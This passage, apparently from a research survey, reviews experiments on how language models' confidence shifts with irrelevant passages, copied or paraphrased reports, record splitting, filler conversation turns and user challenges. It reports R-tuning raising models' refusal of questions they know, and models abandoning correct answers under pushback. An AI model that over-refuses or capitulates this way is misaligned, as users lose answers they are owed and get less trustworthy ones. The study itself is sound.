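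The results also don't isolate the effect of irrelevant text. The researchers grouped questions by how many passages stated or strongly suggested an answer, to separate the gains from each rule, and found that all three rules contributed. But they tested noise invariance on questions with exactly one such passage, and the other passages could be on topic or irrelevant. A more direct test would compare the trained model's confidence with and without irrelevant passages, because a model can have a lower overall ECE and still become more confident when given irrelevant text.

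Zhou and colleagues found that other kinds of training involve a similar trade-off. R-tuning, which teaches a model to say that it doesn't know the answers to questions it has failed, made over-refusal much worse. Given ten documents that lacked the answer, Qwen refused 68% of the questions it knew, up from 36%. Training on examples that included useless documents, with "I don't know" as the target whenever the model lacked the knowledge, reduced this refusal rate to 27%. It also raised the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly refused from 29% to 62%. But when a gold document was available, the same training lowered that share from 86% to 79%, because the model had learned to refuse questions it didn't know even when a document contained the answer.

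## What repeated and overlapping documents do to confidence

A copy of a document supports the same answer as the original, so it can tempt a reader to become more confident in a way that irrelevant text does not. People often count repeated evidence twice, and many language models do too. In most of the experiments published in 2026, models' answers shifted more than they should have when a document was copied, paraphrased or split into several records. The clearest exceptions are two strong models that were told exactly how the reports depended on each other. Most of the experiments recorded which answer a model chose, not how confident it was, so they are better evidence about how much weight models give to repetition than about calibration.

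### What several reports from one source are worth

Double counting means treating reports that share a source of error as if they were independent. When reports are independent, a reader can add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. *Split the Labor* (2026) sets out the conditions under which this sum gives the exact posterior. One condition is that the sources are independent given the correct answer, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. A copy breaks this condition completely because it is wrong whenever the original is, while reports that share only some of their errors break it partly.

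A simple formula covers reports that estimate a quantity with normally distributed errors. Suppose there are k reports whose errors have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average is σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k, while the average of n independent reports has a variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the k reports are worth:

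n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Shao and colleagues take this result from Clemen and Winkler (1985). With a correlation ρ of 0.3, three reports are worth 1.875 independent ones. Each additional report adds less, and the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3 here.

Yes-or-no reports need a different calculation. In the artificial worlds of Shao and colleagues, each source first forms a view, which is correct with probability a. It then sends three reports, each of which misstates that view with probability e. The dependence is the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another from the same source is. The researchers kept every single report 65% reliable and varied only the dependence. At a dependence of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, so the probability that all three reports say "yes" is:

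If "yes" is true: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

If "yes" is false: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

Together, the three reports have a likelihood ratio of 2.87, which raises even odds to a probability of 0.74. A single report has a ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power of 1.702 is about 2.87, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.702 independent ones.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability, starting from 0.50 | Worth under the formula for normal errors |
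|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.65 | 1.000 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.69 | 1.364 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.74 | 1.875 |
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.87 | 3.000 |

Always treating the reports as independent gives a probability of 0.87 in every row, which is more than 20 points too high if they are copies. Always counting them as a single report gives 0.65, which is too low by the same amount if they are independent. At a dependence of 0.3, more reports from the same source would barely help, because the source is right only 74.9% of the time and no number of agreeing reports could justify a higher probability than that.

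### Models that know how the reports depend on each other

Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 of these worlds, 744 at each level of dependence, with six reports from two sources in each. The prompt stated the prior probability (0.25, 0.50 or 0.75), the error rates, the dependence and the source of every report. This information determines an exact posterior for each world. They scored each answer by its squared distance from that posterior, which equals the expected amount by which the answer's Brier score exceeds a perfect reasoner's.

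The four closed models were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering. Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off, though they could still write out some working in the reply.

Without any special instruction, Opus answered within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 2,974 worlds and Sol in 2,975. The other two models made opposite errors. Haiku gave three agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. When the reports were fully dependent, it weighted them like about 2.9 independent reports instead of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 instead of 0.65. Its average error there was 0.0312, slightly higher than the 0.0296 of a program that counts all six reports as independent.

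Luna mostly ignored the reports. Its most common answer was the prior probability, and at the two middle levels of dependence it gave three agreeing reports less weight than a single report deserves. A test that measured only double counting might have scored this underweighting as a success.

Two open models overcounted even more than Haiku. When three reports were fully dependent, Qwen2.5 32B gave them the weight of 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B gave them the weight of 5.5. Gemma's confidence would have been too high even for three independent reports. Both models were prompted not to show their reasoning, so the comparison with the closed models is not a fair test of ability.

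The researchers also replaced one report with a new report, an exact copy of another report, or a paraphrase of that other report. Opus's and Sol's answers moved by the correct amount after a new report, and their answers after a copy and a paraphrase differed by at most 0.0006. Haiku's answer moved by 1.2 to 2.8 times the correct amount after a new report.

### The cost of counting each source once

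A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested a version that tells the model to use only each source's earliest report and treat it as 65% reliable. This gives the exact answer when reports are fully dependent, but it discards evidence at lower levels of dependence.

The table above shows the loss. If three agreeing reports have a dependence of 0.3, a model that follows the instruction answers 0.65 when the evidence justifies 0.74. At a dependence of 0, the reports share a label but make their errors independently, and the model still answers 0.65 when the evidence justifies 0.87.

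The choice of the earliest report does further damage. When a source's reports split two to one, the exact posterior gives the source the weight of one report in favor of the majority. But the earliest report is the odd one out a third of the time. The researchers calculated the average error of three simple rules without running any model:

| Dependence | Count every report | Count each source's earliest report | Count each source's majority once |
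|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

The majority rule also counts each source once, but its error is less than half that of the earliest-report rule at every level below full dependence. Much of the harm therefore comes from which report the instruction keeps. Shao and colleagues did not instruct the models to use the majority rule.

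Opus and Sol followed the earliest-report instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse wherever the rule was inexact. At a dependence of 0, their answers matched the rule's output in all 744 worlds, and their average error rose by 0.044, about a third of the Brier score a perfect reasoner would have in those worlds. Haiku also followed the instruction closely, but its original answers were poor, so the instruction hurt when the reports were less dependent and helped when they were more dependent. Its error rose by 0.0295 at a dependence of 0 and by 0.0066 at 0.3, then fell by 0.0095 at 0.6 and by 0.0302 at 1.

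Luna matched the rule in only 165 of the 744 worlds at a dependence of 0. In 164 of these, the rule's output was the prior, which Luna tended to give anyway. Its error still fell by 0.014, because the instruction moved some of its other answers in the right direction. How well a model follows a count-once instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction helps.

A gentler note had little effect. It explained that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount. It raised none of the four models' errors by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence. But with fully dependent reports, it lowered Haiku's error by only 0.0027, a tenth of the reduction from the count-once instruction. Arranging the reports under source headings lowered the four models' average error by less than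 0.002 at every level of dependence.

### Copied news stories

Metales and colleagues tested whether models count copied news stories as confirmations. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true or false. The models almost never accepted a claim when no report supported it. The table shows the percentage of false claims the models accepted.

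| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies and seven reports on other claims | 40 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
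| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Two reprints were enough to make Llama and phi4 accept most of the claims. A reprint is at most weak evidence for a story, and could hardly justify a jump in acceptance from 6% to 71%. The rise for the two Gemini models was not statistically significant, and Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the extra acceptance did not reflect a better ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

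Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies of a report than after three. Part of phi4's drop comes from replies that exceeded the length limit, which were counted as not accepting the claim. Llama responded only to the number of outlets, accepting no more claims after three copies from one outlet than after a single report. Adding seven reports about other claims lowered Llama's acceptance from 71% to 40% but raised Gemini Pro's from 76% to 99%, so a study of repetition needs to hold the rest of the context constant.

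A second test added "Unsure" as an option, which made it a closer measure of confidence than acceptance alone. With one report, phi4 called 33% of the false claims true and was unsure about the rest. With three copies of the report, it called 96% true. Gemini Pro's share rose from 11% to 59%. The copies therefore shifted the models' answers from unsure to true, as we would expect if repetition inflated confidence.

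A note saying that the copies all came from one wire story had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. It reduced Gemini Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero, which Metales and colleagues describe as following the provenance information. But this looks like an overcorrection, because three copies of a story provide about as much evidence as one, and Gemini Pro accepted 64% of the claims after a single report. Gemini Flash also seemed to overcorrect with ten copies. The note lowered its acceptance to 20%, compared with 93% after a single report. The models may have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable.

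Removing copies before the model reads them reduces this problem. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and used detectors to show the model only one report from each group of apparent copies. Without the detectors, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of false claims. With them, it accepted 9% when the reports were exact copies, 14% when they were rewrites and 34% when they were rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

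This works only if the detector can find the copies. To catch rewrites, the researchers checked what share of a report's names were missing from an earlier report on the same event. Their test reliably separated rewrites by language models from independent reports, but it recognized only 17% of real newspaper reports that drew on the same source. It also cannot catch outlets that agree to spread a false claim without copying each other.

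### Paraphrases and distinct documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared repeated arguments with different ones using GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with an average of nine web documents each. For 200 of the questions, models received up to ten documents that opposed their original answer, either all distinct or all paraphrases of a single document.

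| Model | Answers reversed by distinct documents | Answers reversed by paraphrases | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases reversed a larger share of answers than distinct documents in all four models, by 6 to 12 points. Among the answers that did change, however, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases on average to reverse one, as the last two columns show. In the detailed results for Llama, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Naphade compares the influence of paraphrases to the illusory truth effect and concludes that models treat repetition as consensus.

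Differences between the results for distinct and paraphrased documents may have causes other than repetition. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so some questions may have run out of distinct documents, whereas a language model can write any number of paraphrases. Three-quarters of the documents also contain weak evidence, so a second distinct document may add little. With only one document, neither condition contains repetition, so any difference must come from the choice of documents or from the rewriting.

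The experiment does show that further paraphrases of the same document kept reversing answers, although they should have added nothing. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their probabilities by less than half a point on average, so reasoning alone does not fix the problem. Repetition had a weaker effect when the context already held one document on each side. In that case, Llama 70B responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, but smaller models did not do so consistently.

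Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organizations, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They measured how the normalized probabilities of the two answers changed when each fact had a named source. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating the fact from the less credible source could reverse these preferences.

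A reader who trusts a government registry over a social media post has no reason to believe the post instead when it appears again. Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition on models by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. This shows that the effect of repetition is at least partly separable from source preferences.

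Copies seem to matter much less when the model only has to find a fact. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested models on 1,900 questions about fictional events, giving them one to five documents that each supported the correct answer. Extra copies and paraphrases did not significantly improve accuracy, but documents from different genres, such as a news article and a blog post, improved it by 17% to 47%. The benefit remained in a smaller set of questions where no document contained the answer's exact wording or a close match, so it did not come only from documents that stated the answer more explicitly.

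Ross and colleagues measured only whether the answers were correct. Their results still matter for calibration, because if copies leave accuracy unchanged, any rise in confidence widens an already overconfident model's calibration gap by the same amount. Their questions would work well for testing whether copies raise confidence. The models got only 1% to 3% right without documents, so nearly all their confidence in a correct answer would have to come from the documents.

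### The same words in one record or four

The way a search system divides documents before passing them to a model can by itself change the model's answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) took four 40-word excerpts from a single document and presented them as either one 160-word record or four 40-word records, with the same words in the same order. They tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 66 debatable claims and 138 questions from the web.

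Splitting the text into four records shifted the models 10 to 33 percentage points toward the answer it supported, depending on the model and the question set. Merging four excerpts from separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

The researchers also compared the 160-word record with a record that held only the first excerpt. The three additional excerpts contained new content, but in seven of eight comparisons, adding them affected the models less than splitting the same 160 words did. With Phi-4-mini on the web questions, for example, the new content made a difference of 3 points and the split made a difference of 10.

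Four records also need more headers and labels than one, which added 43 to 63 tokens to the prompt. To rule this out as the cause, Liu, Zhou and Wang built prompts with six slots and the same labels, words and number of tokens, varying only whether the text filled one slot or was spread over four. The effects were still in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons, and 12 were clearly above zero, but they ranged from only 0.6 to 13.3 points. The extra headers and labels may therefore have caused much of the original shift.

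A further experiment with fictional products produced less consistent results. Four short texts in different genres restated the same three facts from an advertising campaign. Spreading the texts over four slots instead of one increased their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral 7B. The effect also depended heavily on the order of the records. For Qwen3 8B, spreading out four independent product tests increased their influence by 41 points in one order and reduced it by 50 in the other, for an average change of −4 points.

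All these shifts are changes in a likelihood share, which differs from a calibrated confidence. The researchers wrote two complete answers of equal length, one for each side, and calculated the total probability that the model would write each one. The share is:

share of answer A = P(A) / ( P(A) + P(B) )

Suppose the model would write answer A with a probability of 0.0006 and answer B with a probability of 0.0002. A's share of their combined probability is 0.75, even though the model would almost always write something else. Small preferences for individual tokens also compound over the length of an answer. If each of ten tokens is 10% more probable in A than in B, A's share is 0.72. Because the questions are debatable, the share can't be compared with accuracy.

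A 25-point shift in this share therefore doesn't mean a model has become 25 points more confident, though it does seem to reflect a real change in what models write. In a related test, the researchers repeated a record four times and let three models write their own answers. The copying caused a 16- to 21-point change in how often the models gave the answer that the record supported.

### Why exact weighting may not carry over to ordinary text

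Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol probably weighed dependent reports so well because the prompt supplied every number needed for Bayes' rule, which turned the task into a calculation. Answers within 0.001 of the exact value suggest arithmetic rather than a general sense of redundancy. Haiku's results also support this explanation. When Shao and colleagues later told it not to show its reasoning, its average reply shrank from 189 tokens to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

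Another version of the prompt omitted the error rates and replaced the numerical dependence with one of four verbal levels. Opus then matched the full-information posterior in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. These misses are not necessarily mistakes, because the prompt no longer contained enough information to determine the exact answer. Opus still came fairly close. At a dependence of 0.3, for example, it treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.857 independent ones instead of 1.702. Opus can therefore still partly discount overlapping reports without the numbers, at least when the prompt identifies which reports share a source.

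Other models also respond to where information came from when the text states this explicitly. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 constructed scenarios that traced each message to an original observation. For Qwen3.5 27B, the share of answers favoring a report changed by 2.0 percentage points when the report was repeated, by 5.7 when a second speaker passed it on, and by 58.7 when the second speaker's report was based on a separate observation. This is roughly the pattern one would want, and Llama and phi4 treated reprints of news stories very differently.

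But a model can recognize a relevant fact without using it. The same Qwen model correctly identified which of two sources had the better record 99% of the time, yet swapping the records changed its answers by less than 1 point. How much a model used provenance also depended on how the evidence was arranged. GPT-6 Sol's answers changed by 42.3 points when two speakers had separate observations instead of a shared one, but by only 0.7 points in scenarios that also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu measured changes in answers without an exact posterior to compare them with, so they could not determine whether a change of 42 or 59 points was the right size.

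Provenance statements can also make a model discount evidence that deserves full weight. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such statements reduced the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, or 1 to 3 percentage points starting from even odds. The one-source note had a much larger effect on Gemini Pro, in the same direction. *Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026) makes the correction outside the model, in a program that combines answers drawn from partly overlapping sets of documents.

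With ordinary documents, a model or program must first work out which ones share a source. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that this is not always possible from the text alone. If a rewritten article and an independently reported one would read the same, no reader, however capable, can tell from the text which one they have. The reader can at best estimate how likely each origin is and choose a confidence between the levels that the two origins would justify.

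The experiments leave this task largely untested. Experiments with natural documents have no exact posterior for partial overlap, and in the ones that do have an exact posterior, the model is told where every report came from. A model could pass every test in which dependence is disclosed and still become overconfident after reading five articles based on one uncited press release.

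## How confidence moves as a conversation or case history grows

A conversation adds text to a language model's context piece by piece, and the model writes much of that text itself. When researchers lengthened conversations with exchanges that contained nothing useful, confidence fell more often than it rose, though the direction depended on the model and on how they measured confidence. Confidence rose most clearly when a user challenged the model's answer. Several of the experiments are small or flawed, and some of their main claims don't hold up.

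### Guessing games with useless hints

The most direct test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used two guessing games. In one, the secret is a thing, such as a television, and each hint answers a yes-or-no question about it. In the other, the secret is a city, and the answers can be more specific, such as that it is in Southeast Asia. To create the games, a language model that knew the secret gave hints to a guesser model until the guesser named the secret and judged that no other answer would fit. The researchers kept only the games that ended this way, 226 about things and 223 about cities, with an average of seven to eight turns. The tested models read these fixed transcripts and guessed after each turn.

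To separate the effect of information from the effect of length, the researchers stopped a game partway through and measured the model's confidence in its guess. They then added either the real next hint or a placebo turn, such as "Are there roads in the city?" with the answer "Yes". They made 40 comparisons, one for every combination of four open models from 2024, five ways of measuring confidence and two games.

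Real hints changed confidence significantly in 27 of the 40 comparisons, and placebos did so in 18. If placebos had no effect, only about two comparisons would have reached significance by chance, so the models did react to them. Average confidence fell after a placebo in 26 comparisons and rose in 14. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Measure | Things, real hint | Things, placebo | Cities, real hint | Cities, placebo |
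|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | +2.6 | −1.9 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
| Stated after reasoning | +3.4 | −0.7 | +5.7 | −0.2 |
| Self-consistency | +1.7 | +0.8 | +9.8 | −1.8 |
| P(True) | +0.5 | −3.9 | +14.1 | +5.6 |
| P(Sufficient) | +12.5 | −3.9 | +3.6 | −10.7 |

The exception is P(True) in the city game, where two of the four models became much more confident after a placebo. Llama 3.1 8B's P(True) rose by 11.75 points after a placebo, more than the 9.69 points it rose after a real hint. Qwen2.5 72B's rose by 14.61 points after a placebo and 29.27 after a real hint. Zhang and colleagues attribute these increases to the length of the conversation. Length can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) barely changed in Llama 3.1 70B and fell by 3.78 points in Qwen2.5 7B. In the game about things, the placebo lowered Qwen2.5 7B's P(True) by 12.93 points.

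Stated confidence moved less after a placebo, by −5.3 to +3.4 points, and most of these changes were not significant. It also changed inconsistently after real hints. One hint about a city raised Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence by 12.53 points on average, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 9.29. A fall after a real hint isn't always a mistake, since the hint may rule out the model's top guess and leave several others about equally likely. Stated confidence started between 69% and 91%, while the models' accuracy over all turns was only 13% to 34%, so any inflation from a placebo was small compared with the existing overconfidence.

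The placebo results cover confidence but not accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether calibration changed. The researchers also added only one placebo at a time, so we don't know whether ten in a row would have a larger effect.

### When evidence seems to become less sufficient

P(Sufficient), the probability a model gives that the information provided is enough to establish the answer, fell after a placebo (a filler hint) in seven of its eight comparisons. For Llama 3.1 70B in the city game, it fell from 14.27% to 2.97% after a placebo but rose to 27.58% after a real hint. Zhang and colleagues consider this a strength because the measure distinguishes real hints from placebos and "penalizes" the placebos.

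The fall in confidence is still an error. A useless exchange doesn't remove any hints, so evidence that was sufficient before is still sufficient, and confidence should not change. If the evidence was rarely sufficient at that point in the game, the lower confidence may have been more accurate, but only because the placebo happened to correct an earlier overestimate.

P(Sufficient) also failed to distinguish hints from filler in one of the larger models. In the city game, it fell from 64.96% to 53.16% after a placebo and to 51.98% after a real hint for Qwen2.5 72B. A real hint can only narrow the set of possible cities, so it should never make the evidence less sufficient. The results also list 51.98% as the same model's starting P(True), so one of the two figures may be a copying error. If the starting P(True) is wrong, the 14.61-point rise is wrong too.

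### Whether the placebos were really uninformative

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the placebo with the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". This exchange may give the model information. If it refers to the hints already given, the answer confirms that they are valid, and a model that had some doubt about those hints should become slightly more confident in a guess that fits them.

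The question doesn't appear in the published list of placebos, which has 30 for cities and 26 for things. Most of the city questions work as placebos because every city has roads, buildings and inhabitants, but a few have suggestive wording. For example, asking whether electricity is available "in parts of the city" hints that other parts have none.

The questions listed for things are less reliably neutral. They include "Is it part of reality?" and a question about whether the thing could, in theory, be observed or detected. Answering yes rules out unicorns, unless an earlier hint had already done so. Other questions, such as whether the Moon is larger than the Sun, are uninformative but so unrelated to the game that a model might treat them as a sign that something has gone wrong.

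A placebo could also carry information because someone chose to mention it, as in the conversational explanation of human dilution. That is less likely in these games because the questions appear in the transcript as the model's own and the user only answers them, so the user never chose to bring up roads. But a player who has just asked whether a city has roads doesn't seem to know much about the city, and that cue might be why P(Sufficient) fell.

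These doubts matter most for small changes, because a shift of two or three points could be a reasonable response to an imperfect placebo. A rise of 12 points in response to something true of every city is much harder to justify.

### The same hints in a shorter form

Zhang and colleagues also changed the length of the context while keeping its information about the same. They replaced the conversation with a summary of one or two sentences containing all the hints so far. Accuracy barely changed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 25% to 27% in the game about things, and Llama 3.1 70B went from 34% to 32%. Confidence often changed much more, as these examples from the paper show:

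| Model and game | Measure | Conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, things | P(Sufficient) | 63% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, things | P(Sufficient) | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cities | P(True) | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cities | Stated | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, cities | Stated | 81% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, cities | Stated after reasoning | 84% | 91% |

With the shorter summary, confidence fell for the smaller Llama model but rose for the larger one in the same game, so the amount of text alone does not explain the change. The summary also removed the question-and-answer format, which may matter more than length. Either way, a model's confidence depends partly on how the evidence is presented, even when its accuracy does not.

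### Medical cases that grow one fact at a time

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models wait for enough evidence before diagnosing a patient. Its test, MedEVM, uses 1,050 published case reports, each with about 26 facts and ten possible diagnoses. The model receives one fact per turn and either waits for the next one or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case. Three other AI models marked the earliest turn at which the facts single out the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. The agreed turn was 21 on average.

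One of the experiments added text with no new diagnostic information. At several points in each case, the researchers made two copies of the history, then added a repeat of an earlier finding to one and an irrelevant remark, such as "The weather is sunny today," to the other. The model chose its next action for each copy. Across nine open models, 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons produced either two different diagnoses or a diagnosis for one copy and a decision to wait for the other.

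This disagreement doesn't show which way confidence moved. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis once its confidence reaches 80%, and it is now at 79%. If the repeated finding raises this to 81% and the weather remark changes nothing, the outputs differ. They also differ if the remark raises it to 81% and the repetition changes nothing. If the model starts at 81%, they differ when only one of the additions lowers it to 79%. The first case is double counting and the last could be dilution, but all three count equally toward the disagreement rate.

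The rate also does not measure how far confidence moved, because a small change near the threshold can alter the output. Another of Feng and colleagues' experiments suggests that this happens often. They shuffled the facts that came before the decisive one, leaving the evidence itself unchanged. When the model reached the decisive fact in both versions, its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were usually very similar. On a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 0.69, eight of the nine models averaged between 0.009 and 0.044. The same models still reached different final outcomes in 6% to 21% of these pairs.

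Feng and colleagues measured the models' probabilities before and after adding the repeated or irrelevant text, but their appendix reports only how often the outputs differed, not whether the probabilities rose or fell. MedEVM therefore doesn't show whether repeating a finding makes a model more confident. The appendix does report a direction for misleading evidence, which raised the probability of a wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 points more when it was strong than when it was weak.

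A later test compared the altered cases with the original ones. It gives the percentage of cases in which the final outcome changed after the researchers inserted text:

| Model | Repeated finding | Irrelevant text | Paraphrased finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.7 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.6 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.7 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
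| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 31.5 |

The rates differ widely between models but hardly at all between kinds of text. If models were counting repeated findings as new evidence, we would expect repetition to change outcomes at a noticeably different rate from remarks about the weather. The similar rates suggest that any interruption has about the same effect, or that much of the change is random. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the outcome changes when the same case is run again. In a separate control, reassigning the letters A to J among the diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes.

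For Claude Opus 4.8, many of the changes may be between giving a diagnosis and giving none, because it gave none in 60% of the original cases. The researchers also built a system that supplies medical reference notes and requires the model to quote supporting facts before submitting a diagnosis. With this system, inserted text changed only 1.1% to 3.8% of outcomes.

### The model's own earlier replies

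Each request in MedEVM also contains the model's previous actions. By turn 20, a cautious model has a record of 19 decisions to wait, which contain no information about the patient. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of this record by keeping all the facts about the patient but showing only the two most recent actions.

The change was large for some models. The share of cases left without a diagnosis dropped from 39.5% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 56% to 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. Accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points in all five models tested. A long record of waiting apparently made further waiting more likely. This is good evidence that a model's own replies can influence its later ones without adding information about the case. However, the result concerns the decision to answer rather than confidence, and the influence was toward hesitation.

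In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) hypothesized that a model would become more confident as it elaborated on its own answer. Harshavardhan followed each question with four prompts that added no information, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" For comparison, Harshavardhan also asked the model the same question in five new chats.

The study was planned with 150 questions, but its conversations used only 15 per model, five each on factual, technical and open-ended topics. From the first turn to the fifth, average stated confidence fell by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.7 points for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude's change was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing three models. Nearly all of Claude's drop came from the five open-ended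 questions, on which its average confidence fell by 9.4 points.

Confidence in factual answers didn't change, but it started at 98% to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise. The follow-ups also weren't all neutral. One asked the model what it was most and least confident about, which invites reasons for doubt.

The calibration results are harder to accept. A fresh chat contains nothing from the previous one, so the model can't improve between attempts, and all five should have about the same ECE apart from chance. Yet Gemini's ECE dropped from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second, which Harshavardhan describes as a natural improvement that the longer conversations prevented. A difference this large probably comes from how the study scored the answers, especially as open-ended questions have no single correct answer. ECE also varied widely in the conversations. For GPT-5.2, it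 went from 0.355 to 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629 over five turns. The study therefore provides no real evidence about calibration, and its evidence about confidence is weak.

### Answers under challenge

The effect is much clearer when the user pushes back. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,000 test questions from each of three question sets. After the model answered, they sent a randomly chosen challenge, such as "Are you certain about that?" or "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." They repeated this until the model changed its answer, for up to five turns.

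Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from the first turn to the second in 42 of the 45 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure. The five confidence measures included token scores, stated confidence and self-consistency. For Llama 3.1 8B's token score on TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.264.

A challenge gives a model some reason to doubt its answer, because people are more likely to object to wrong answers than to right ones. One of the eight kinds of challenge also proposed a different answer. This should make a model less confident, but the models became more overconfident. They also abandoned correct answers far more often than they corrected wrong ones, which lowered accuracy. The higher expected calibration error (ECE) could come from lower accuracy, higher confidence or both.

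A comparison later in the paper helps to separate the two. The researchers took the answers that the models gave after a challenge and recalculated their token scores after the original question alone. Because the answers are identical, so is their accuracy, and only the confidence can differ. The figures appear to be for TriviaQA.

| Model | ECE, first answer | ECE, second answer with the conversation | ECE, second answer without it |
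|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.247 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.103 |

Without the conversation, the second answers are about as well calibrated as the first. Most of the extra error therefore comes from the conversation's effect on the token scores. Since the models were overconfident at the second turn, the conversation must have made their answers more probable without making them more accurate.

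Token scores can rise because a model copies words already in the conversation, either by repeating its first answer or by adopting one the user proposed. An earlier reply that shows the expected format also raises them. Higher token scores therefore don't necessarily reflect greater confidence in the answer. Stated confidence can't rise in this way, yet its ECE also increased in eight of nine combinations, including by 0.20 for Llama on TriviaQA. There is no equivalent comparison for stated confidence, so falling accuracy may explain more of that increase. The researchers also ran their initial analysis with five random seeds and reported only the best results, so it is unclear how much the figures vary between runs.

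Zhang, Li and colleagues then trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from the model's internal activity. The network's estimates had an ECE below 0.10 on the first two turns for all three models and question sets. In one example, the model answered that Henry IV was the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. The estimate rose from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75 as the model kept the same answer through two challenges. When the model switched to the wrong answer, Henry of Grosmont, the estimate fell to 0.44.

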